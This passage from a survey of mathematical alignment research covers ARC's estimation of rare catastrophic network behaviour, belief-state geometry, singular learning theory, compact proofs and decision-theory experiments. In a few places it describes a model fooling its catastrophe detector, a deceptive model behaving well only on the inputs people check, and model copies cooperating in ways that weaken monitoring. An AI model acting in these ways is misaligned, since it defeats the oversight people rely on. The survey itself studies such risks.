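The pattern also depends on the resources each kind of project requires, which change over time. Suppose 20 new projects join the invented field, all of them proving things about current networks. The old rule is now right about 80 of 120 projects, or 67 percent, while guessing "proof or argument" every time is right 54 percent of the time. The advantage of knowing the label has fallen from 25 percentage points to about 12, though none of the original projects has changed.

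Experiments have become easier for people with theories about agents in general. When MIRI published its first agenda, no one could give an existing program a decision problem in plain English and ask what it would do. A researcher can now run that experiment on a language model in an afternoon. The model may be a poor stand-in for the agents in the theory, but having nothing to test is no longer a reason to avoid experiments.

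Proofs may also be getting easier to obtain, because AI systems now produce them at research level. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, found a proof in number theory that avoided the step from analysis to probability taken in all earlier work on the subject since a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős.

Help of this kind is most useful once someone has stated precisely what needs proving. ARC's researchers can do that when they ask how accurately a given amount of computation can estimate a network's average output. In the agent foundations agenda, the hardest part was often finding the right statement, such as a definition of what it would mean for a machine to learn well about a world that contains it. Easier proofs would therefore probably benefit the mathematics of current networks first, adding to the exceptions.

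AI could also strengthen the usual pattern by making ordinary experiments on language models even cheaper. If researchers respond mainly by running more of them, the largest cell in the table will grow fastest. "Prosaic" would then become a better guide to method, and the mathematician's ten projects would be even harder to find.

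## Mathematical research on current neural networks: estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC, which Christiano founded, wants to calculate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic. Its researchers work mainly by proof and calculation, and they care about networks that companies produce by ordinary training. This makes ARC's programme the clearest case of mathematical research on prosaic AI.

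The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the intended use. Developers build a detector that reads a model's outputs and marks each one as catastrophic or not. They search for the kinds of input that set it off most often, and train the model to set it off less. A model cleverer than the detector might fool it, but ARC leaves that problem to a separate line of work. Even with a perfect detector, developers who test a million inputs will almost certainly see nothing wrong if the model behaves catastrophically on only one input in a billion.

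Knowledge of how the system works can make up for this. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent and that each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. This estimate depends on the analysis being right. If a single hidden cause produced all three conditions, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

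ARC wants an algorithm that takes an explanation of a network and produces the estimate, because it thinks an adequate explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. Most interpretability research aims instead at a partial understanding that a person can follow.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that calculation can always do at least as well as sampling. The matching sampling principle concerns any architecture, meaning any fixed layout of a program whose weights are left open. It holds that every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that the estimator meets three conditions:

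1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than the error from averaging those runs, which is ε² times the variance of the output.
3. It is "mechanistic".

An explanation could produce a good estimate just by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, and asks for estimates that are good on average over randomly chosen contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

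The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some networks have effectively random outputs, with no structure for an explanation to use. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling in these hard cases to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. It also expects that an algorithm could find the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. Doubling the computation would be worthwhile if it avoided a catastrophe, but no one has proved either expectation.

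The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the working rule that a mechanistic estimator never assumes unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Its example is whether more numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. If each number scores +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd count, the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with even counts and 480 with odd counts, for a total score of +40. Sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it treats the unchecked numbers as similar to the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. It would then return 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, because the checked numbers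 contribute only their own scores to the average.

Both people may pick their 1,000 numbers at random, since the rule excludes extrapolation but not randomness. The rule also applies to a network's parts, so someone who sees two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs may not assume that they do so on the rest. The rule is strict because a deceptive model would behave well on the inputs that people check, and an estimator that extrapolated from those inputs would be wrong about the cases that matter.

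In 2026 ARC tried to replace the vague word with an exact criterion. Sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so the sum of the errors over ever larger numbers of runs grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite, which means beating sampling by a small margin. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with this purely formal property. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture for an idealised kind of computation and makes it very likely that the main version is false.

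The matching sampling principle could still be true, since it only requires an estimation method to match sampling, not outperform it. However, nobody can prove or refute it in its present form, because its third condition hasn't yet been stated mathematically.

### From one neuron to a network

ARC's most successful method, cumulant propagation, estimates a network's average output over random inputs. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance (or the covariance, for two quantities), and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, every cumulant beyond the second is zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

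Consider a single neuron whose input *z* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, its average output is the average of max(*z*, 0):

∫₀^∞ *z* · e^(−*z*²/2) / √(2π) d*z* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The calculation is exact, whereas sampling would give a noisy estimate of the average output. The average of the squared output is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341 and the standard deviation is about 0.584. With 100 samples, the standard error is a tenth of that, about 0.058, so a typical estimate would be off by about 15 percent.

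Suppose a second-layer neuron adds the outputs of two such neurons, whose inputs are independent, and applies ReLU to the sum. The sum has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.682. Both outputs are zero or positive, so the sum is never negative, ReLU doesn't change it, and the true average output is still 0.798. The easiest approximation treats the sum as a bell curve with the same mean and variance, which gives an average output of 0.871. This is too high because 17 percent of the bell curve lies below zero, and ReLU raises that part to zero.

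The true distribution is lopsided, with many values at or near zero and a long tail to the right. Including the third cumulant lowers the estimate by 0.039, to 0.833, which removes about half of the error.

Width also helps, because the distribution of a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions is close to a bell curve. If the second-layer neuron subtracts one of the two outputs from the other, the bell-curve estimate is 17 percent too high. If it adds 128 such outputs and subtracts another 128, the estimate is only about 0.04 percent too high.

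For a whole network, the version that tracks means and covariances works as follows.

1. Start with the inputs, which all have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of each other.
2. Pass the means and covariances through the layer's weights. This step is exact, because the mean and variance of a weighted sum follow from the means and covariances of its terms.
3. Pass them through ReLU. Treat each neuron's input as a bell curve, and calculate the mean and variance of its output as in the example. For each pair of neurons, multiply the covariance of their inputs by the probability that the first input is positive and by the probability that the second is.
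4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, pass the result through the final weights, and return the mean.

Higher-order versions carry third and fourth cumulants as well and use them to correct step 3.

### The May 2026 results

Wu and colleagues prove their theorems for networks in which every layer has the same width *n* and the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/*n*. The algorithm receives the weights of one such network and estimates its average output. Running the network once takes on the order of *n*² arithmetic operations, so estimating the average by sampling, to a typical error of ε, takes on the order of *n*²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation takes on the order of *n*/ε², provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*² as the network widens. It can reach any such precision because tracking cumulants up to order *K* leaves a squared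 error of about 1/*n*^*K*.

The researchers compared each estimate with a reference value from about 17 billion samples. For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they were mostly 10 to 100 times better. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth cumulants did worse than sampling.

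The error analysis had shown that a neuron's covariance with other neurons shrinks as the network widens, while its variance doesn't. The variances therefore need a more accurate approximation than the covariances, so the algorithm has to handle them separately. To test whether the theory had contributed anything, Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one. The error then stopped falling with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

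The results on rare events matter most for ARC's purpose. The team replaced the last ReLU with a switch that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output became the probability of an unusual event. They compared cumulant propagation with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 samples. If an event has a probability of about one in 570,000, that many samples will miss it about 99 times in 100 and give an estimate of zero. Otherwise, the event will usually appear once and the estimate will be about 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30 percent for events this rare. It outperformed every alternative the team tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

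Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, by lowering a calculated estimate of the difference between them. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. But if it could be made to work for large models, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in any training example.

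### Depth, speed and training

Each layer adds to the error of the bell-curve approximation, whereas the error from sampling does not build up with depth in this way. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the approximation's squared error grows in proportion to (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, and their tests roughly agree. For a method that tracks third cumulants, doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by eight.

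The method also compares better with sampling when measured by arithmetic operations than by running time. On actual hardware it often took longer than sampling, although it was still faster for networks with two hidden layers. This is the least worrying limit, because most of the running time went to a small share of the arithmetic that the team had programmed inefficiently.

The most serious limit is that the networks were untrained, with random weights. Training can make particular high-order relationships between neurons important, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order cumulants will miss them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights.

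ARC has a theoretical reason to watch training as well as inspect the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would reveal nothing beyond the network's outputs. An observer who had watched the network's structure form during training might still be able to describe it.

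The inductive step is a long way off. By late 2025 ARC had partial results for very wide networks with a single hidden layer in which only the final layer of weights is trained. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a set of small networks that ARC had trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, whereas the leading language models have many billions. ARC's researchers had put substantial effort into understanding the next network up, which had 432 parameters, but had failed.

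Real inputs raise another difficulty, since what people type into a chatbot, such as homework questions and requests for relationship advice, doesn't follow a bell curve. ARC is willing to learn the distribution of these inputs from samples, because that distribution hasn't been optimised in the way the model has. Training has optimised the model to look good to people and possibly to fool them.

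### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened ARC's estimation problem to outsiders. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of random networks and estimated their average outputs using no more than a fixed amount of arithmetic. Any method was allowed, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

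The first round with prizes didn't support this. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
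| Main test of Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

The last column explains much of the result. If the error depends on depth divided by width, Phase 1 was far outside the range where ARC's method had done well, and Phase 2 returned to that range. The Phase 1 outcome is therefore compatible with the theory. But it counts against the expectation that someone would soon find a mechanistic method for deep networks, since contestants had prize money as an incentive and AI assistants to help them look for one.

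Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged the two approaches, giving 75 percent of the weight to a version of covariance propagation and 25 percent to sampling. On a public set of 100 networks, its error was about a quarter lower than its baseline's, and it used less than a tenth of the allowed computation. But published entries are a poor guide to the best ones. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey, cites a write-up whose author found 864 higher-scoring submissions, almost all of them undocumented.

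### Does deep learning advance only by experiment?

ARC's later work answers part of Aschenbrenner's 2023 objection that deep learning advances by experiment and not by proof.

The work is mathematical, but ARC has tested it against experiments throughout. Anyone can check ARC's estimate by running a network billions of times, and Phase 1 of the contest showed publicly where the methods fall short. The theory was also necessary, because the algorithm is not competitive without the adjustments that came from the error analysis. For the rarest events, Aschenbrenner's preferred method has a weakness that better engineering cannot remove, because it can only reveal failures that happen during testing.

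Still, ARC's own history partly supports Aschenbrenner. ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022, but it says it found the details that made the method accurate only after it adopted the goal of beating sampling. A measurable target drove progress here, as it does in the rest of deep learning. More importantly, Aschenbrenner doubted that proofs would align real systems, and three years later the best results are about untrained networks. ARC has refuted the idea that mathematics can't produce useful results about neural networks, but it hasn't yet given much reason to think that the mathematics will be ready in time, so it makes sense for Christiano to treat the programme as a backup.

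### Classifying ARC's claims

The programme contains several claims that need separate entries.

| Claim | Assumed AI | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Matching sampling principle | Any program, though ARC wants it for trained neural networks | Argument for a conjecture |
| Running times of Wu and colleagues | Current methods (wide, untrained networks) | Proof |
| Advantage over sampling at width 256 | Current methods | Experiment (test system: random ReLU networks) |
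| Plan to estimate and reduce catastrophes | Current methods | Argument |

Readers are most likely to misread the first row. ARC states the principle for every architecture, and one special case covers any computer program that stops within a million steps. The principle isn't a theory of agency, because a program needn't have goals or make decisions to fall under it, but someone who read only the principle might group ARC's work with general theories of agents. ARC's plan, however, depends on tracking a neural network as training changes its weights. If advanced AI didn't come from this sort of training, the principle might still be true, but the plan would no longer apply.

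Training on calculated estimates would fit Christiano's definition of prosaic AI, although one might call it a new way to build AI. It would still adjust the weights of a neural network step by step to lower a loss, and would require no new idea about how intelligence works.

ARC's balance of methods is also changing. Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on the conjecture that the OpenAI model refuted. They now call this a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, so ARC may come to rely more on argument while still studying the same kind of AI.

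## Mathematical research on transformers: what they represent, how they learn and what can be proved

ARC's best results are about networks with random weights. Three other programmes apply mathematics to transformers during or after training. Belief-state geometry predicts what a transformer represents, singular learning theory describes how it changes as it learns, and compact proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy.

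### Belief-state geometry

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and prints a string of 0s and 1s. In state A it prints "1" with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.3. After each symbol, it switches to the other state with a fixed probability. This is a hidden Markov process. An observer who sees only the symbols can best predict the next one by keeping track of how likely the machine is to be in each state.

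If the observer starts from even odds and sees a "1", the probability of A becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

If the machine then switches state with probability 0.1, the probability of A before the next symbol is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. A second "1" would raise it to 0.85. The general rule is

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾).

Here η is the observer's list of probabilities, or belief state, and *x* is the new symbol. Row *i*, column *j* of the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability that a machine in state *i* prints *x* and moves to state *j*.

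With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. Each symbol the observer sees moves the point, and the points the observer can reach may form an intricate pattern. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would contain a copy of this pattern.

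The prediction came from a theorem about recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. For such a network to predict as well as possible, its memory must hold all the information from the past that helps predict any part of the future. Two belief states can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones, so a network that didn't distinguish them would eventually make worse predictions. Transformers have no single running memory, so the theorem only suggests a hypothesis about them. The theorem also doesn't imply that the beliefs will be easy to read. Someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts one of the test processes perfectly without storing the beliefs in the simple form that Shai and colleagues looked for.

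Their main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Its reachable belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on strings from this process. At each position in a string, the network holds a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers recorded this list for every possible input and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of its numbers that came closest to the correct probabilities of the three hidden states. When they plotted these sums, the plot showed the same fractal.

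A regression on 64 numbers might produce a good match by accident, so the researchers ran controls. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the inputs placed the other 80 percent correctly. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design.

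A second process repeatedly prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed the distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For distances between next-symbol predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information about later symbols even though it was trained to predict only the next one. However, the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the numbers from all the layers.

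Transformers can't apply the exact update rule step by step, because each step needs the result of the one before, while attention handles all the earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out an approximation that attention can carry out. It starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. For one version of Mess3, the equations imply that attention to a symbol should shrink by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, and the trained transformer's attention closely followed this curve. The attention layer produced a different fractal from the correct one, and the multilayer perceptron after it turned that fractal into the correct one. The equations also reproduced the attention layer's fractal. This is better evidence than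 the original match, because the theory accounts for the intermediate steps as well as the result.

### Belief states in ordinary text

No one knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so a language model's beliefs about them can't be compared with the correct ones. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore created ordinary-looking text with a known hidden state. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, generated the text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. Jerpelea ordered the directions in a ring and switched to one of the current direction's two neighbours about every 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents.

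A regression on this transformer's activity recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The recovered beliefs identified the active direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal observer who knew the whole process. But a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, which requires no knowledge of the ring.

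Jerpelea found clearer evidence in the average activity for each direction. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true one fitted these averages best. It did not stand out in the second transformer. So the first transformer had learned the order of the hidden states from text that looked ordinary, though the ring was a minor part of its activity.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief-like structure in the larger Gemma 2 9B without planting any. The search found 13 groups of features (directions in the network's activity that tend to have a recognisable meaning) whose joint activity seemed to fill a triangle or its equivalent with more corners. If a group encodes a belief, the position in the triangle should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, and none of three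 randomly assembled groups did. One of the five also scored highest when Levinson pushed the activity towards a corner and checked whether the text changed as expected. But the random groups did about as well on that check as most of the groups from the search, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports belief-like structure in pretrained language models, so far only for numerical inputs.

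Another difficulty is that a full belief state for real text would need far more numbers than the residual stream contains, as Shai and colleagues pointed out. Twenty yes-or-no facts, for example, have about a million combinations, each with its own probability. But if the facts are independent, 20 probabilities contain the same information. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that small transformers keep a separate belief for each independent process. This shows how a network could save space, although the facts that matter in ordinary text are rarely independent.

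### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which studies how freely a network's weights can change without making its predictions worse. The learning coefficient measures this freedom.

If a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the best weight is 0, and the loss stays below a small threshold ε when *w* is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). If the loss is *w*⁴, the best weight is still 0, but the range is −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. The learning coefficient, λ, is the exponent of ε, so it is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0 to λ.

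For a network with many weights, the volume of the low-loss region shrinks roughly as ε^λ. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their exponents add, so *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has a coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Steepness does not change the exponent, so a loss of 100*w*² gives a narrower range than *w*² but has the same coefficient. The coefficient behaves like half the number of weights that matter, and a low value means the network has found a simple solution.

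Watanabe's main result explains when a learner prefers a simple solution. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it with each example. After *n* examples, most of the probability lies near the solution with the lowest value of

*n* × (average loss) + λ log *n*,

leaving out smaller terms. Suppose a simple solution has a coefficient of 10, while a complicated one has a coefficient of 20 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example. The simple solution wins until 0.01*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, which happens at about 9,100 examples. The learner then switches to the complicated one quite suddenly. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient wins, a consequence that *Patterning* (2026) uses.

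Companies don't train networks in this way, and nobody has proved that the same trade-off governs ordinary training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore tested the idea by experiment in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text and saved copies along the way. They estimated each copy's coefficient by randomly varying its weights near their current values and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They then marked the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing and looked at what the model had learned between them.

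| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Parts of the attention mechanism began to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Learned to continue a repeated sequence as it had gone the first time |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

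The first four stages appeared in all five training runs the team compared. The method needs no prior knowledge of what a model will learn, which would be useful for noticing new abilities. But the researchers looked for changes in behaviour after drawing the boundaries between stages, and such a search might find something in any long stretch of training. The results also fit the theory imperfectly. The coefficient fell during the third stage, whereas the switches in Watanabe's standard account, like the one in the example above, raise it. Strictly speaking, the coefficient is also defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training hasn't reached.

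### Singular learning theory in a larger model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran a stricter test on Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released 154 copies from different points in its training. The task was to close nested brackets correctly. Before measuring any coefficients, they disabled and altered parts of the model to find which ones it uses for this task, and identified 26 of its 144 components. They could then check the theory against this independent result.

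Removing components with higher estimated coefficients tended to have a larger effect. At the end of training, the rank correlation between coefficient and effect was 0.64. But for brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the responsible components, it was only 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard way of estimating the coefficient. Its random moves changed each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so it wasn't measuring the immediate surroundings of the trained weights. When they restricted the moves to a region where the predictions stayed almost the same, the ordinary curvature of the loss accounted for nearly all of the estimate. At one typical setting, everything else made up about 0.03 percent of it. The estimate also kept growing as they measured on a finer scale, when it should have settled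 at a fixed value.

Singular learning theory mainly improves on curvature, an older and simpler measure, by distinguishing a *w*⁴ direction from one with no effect at all. That distinction made almost no difference here, which is awkward for the theory. The comparison covers only one model and one artificial task, so it may not hold elsewhere. But anyone who uses the coefficient to monitor a large model should now check whether curvature would do just as well.

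Exact values would remove the need for estimation, but mathematicians can derive them only for networks much simpler than transformers. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives formulas for shallow networks with quadratic functions, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves upper bounds for three-layer networks.

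### Compact proofs

Running a model on every input in a finite set proves how accurate it is on that set, but this becomes impractical as the set grows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a model works makes a shorter proof possible.

They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, with attention but no multilayer perceptron. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

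The researchers then examined one model closely and found a simple mechanism, which they confirmed in the others. The model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 59, 59, 60, 59, the 60 gets about 53 percent of the attention. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem states that the calculation never overestimates a model's accuracy, whatever the model's weights are. A computer then runs the calculation on a particular model's weights. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation serves as the length of the proof.

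One theorem uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the model must be right on the input 7, 60, 23, 12 if it is right on simpler inputs such as 7, 60, 7, 12 and 23, 60, 23, 12, in which all the numbers except the largest and the last are the same. The proof therefore needs to check only the simpler inputs. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, it can also assume the worst order each time without weakening the result much. An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size to treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group.

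| Proof | Operations | Cost if the range of numbers doubles | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 32 times as much | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | About 34 million | 8 times as much | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | About 2 million | 4 times as much | 70.2% |

A proof that checks only the simpler inputs is about four million times shorter and still guarantees 95 percent accuracy. The shortest proofs guarantee much less accuracy because they have to assume the worst about everything they leave out. For example, two parts of the network may depend on the same number. A short proof takes the worst case for each part separately, even if the two worst cases require different values of that number and so can't occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving most of the shared dependence into one part before taking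 the worst cases. Without this step, the proof in the last row guarantees only 34.9 percent accuracy at about the same length.

They also compared models using proofs of the same length, and could prove higher accuracy for models whose attention more closely matched the simple description. Proofs can therefore be used to test explanations, even if no one ever proves a large model safe, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using them this way.

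### Why the proofs are hard to scale

The main obstacle is the small irregularities that no explanation covers. If 10,000 of them each add or subtract up to 1 unit of error, and their signs are random and unrelated, the total will typically be around 100. A proof that doesn't establish how they combine must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10,000. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their one-layer models. When they simplified three of the matrices behind attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors cancel. One way out is to accept estimates that presume typical behaviour. ARC, which also funded Gross and colleagues' project, takes this approach.

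The other obstacle is labour, since people had to devise a new proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to replace the human explanation with a crosscoder, a second network trained to express the activity of many layers in terms of one set of features, and produce proofs from that. This may remove much of the labour, but errors still accumulate. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for individual multilayer perceptron layers but none for the whole model. The proof has to treat each interaction between features as a possible error, and the errors were too large.

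A narrower kind of proof covers only one chosen input and all small changes to it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* to certify facts about a transformer's attention, such as which tokens receive the most. This can confirm that an observation wasn't a fluke of one exact input, but it gives no information about inputs further away.

### Classifying the three programmes

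All three programmes aim to explain networks built with current methods, so all are prosaic alignment research when done for the sake of alignment. Some of the mathematics is more general. The theorem behind belief-state geometry applies to anything that predicts a sequence as well as possible, and Watanabe's results cover many statistical models besides neural networks. But the claims that make the work relevant to alignment are about transformers.

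| Programme | Supported by proof | Supported by experiment | Test systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-state geometry | What an ideal predictor must keep track of | Trained transformers store it in a readable form | Small transformers, Gemma 2 9B |
| Singular learning theory | Which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers | The coefficient changes as a transformer learns | Transformers with 3 million and 1 billion parameters |
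| Compact proofs | Minimum accuracy of each model | Better explanations give shorter or stronger proofs | 151 one-layer transformers |

Labelling all three programmes "theory" would hide a difference in how they depend on experiments. The proofs in belief-state geometry and singular learning theory are about an idealised learner, so a sceptic would have to check the experiments meant to show that real transformers resemble it. If those experiments were mistaken, the theorems would still be true but irrelevant to real transformers. In compact proofs, the guarantee for a particular model does not depend on experiments. Experiments helped the researchers find the explanation used in the proof, but a wrong explanation would only weaken the guarantee.

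### Frontier models

The strongest results in each programme come from systems far simpler than the most capable models that companies have built. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The evidence becomes weaker as the models and tasks become more realistic, but for different reasons. Levinson's results may be uncertain only because nobody knows the correct beliefs for ordinary text. A proof that guarantees nothing doesn't count against a model either, because the model may be accurate even though nobody can prove it. The result from Ji and colleagues is more troubling, because they had an independent standard to measure against and found that the theory's distinctive part contributed little.

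Larger versions of the same results would still leave out much of what matters for safety. Researchers might learn from belief-state geometry that a model assigns a high probability to being tested, but not what it will do as a result, which may depend on later training that rewards results instead of accurate prediction. Developers might see from a change in the learning coefficient that a model has learned something, but they would still have to find out what.

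Compact proofs require an exact definition of a correct answer, and no one has written one for "does what people want" as they can for "the largest of four numbers". The proofs also guarantee only average accuracy, while the worst failures may be rare. Even the 95.3 percent guarantee for the small transformers allows mistakes on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and it doesn't identify which inputs those are.

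## Experiments on decision theory with language models

ARC's programme and the research on transformers both apply mathematics to current neural networks. Conversely, researchers now run experiments on decision theory, a problem in the agent foundations agenda, with language models as the agents.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a practical reason for these tests. Some decision theories favour cooperating with copies of oneself even without communication. Models that reason this way might work together well, but it might also be harder to use one copy to monitor another.

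### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already predicted what the agent will do, and it put the million in the closed box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

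Evidential decision theory judges an action by the results the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected payoffs are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The theory therefore recommends taking one box.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice can't change what is in the closed box. Whether that box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, so the theory recommends taking both.

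Let *s* be a possible state of the closed box and *u*(*a*, *s*) the payoff of action *a* in that state. The two theories give the value of *a* as

evidential: Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

causal: Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*).

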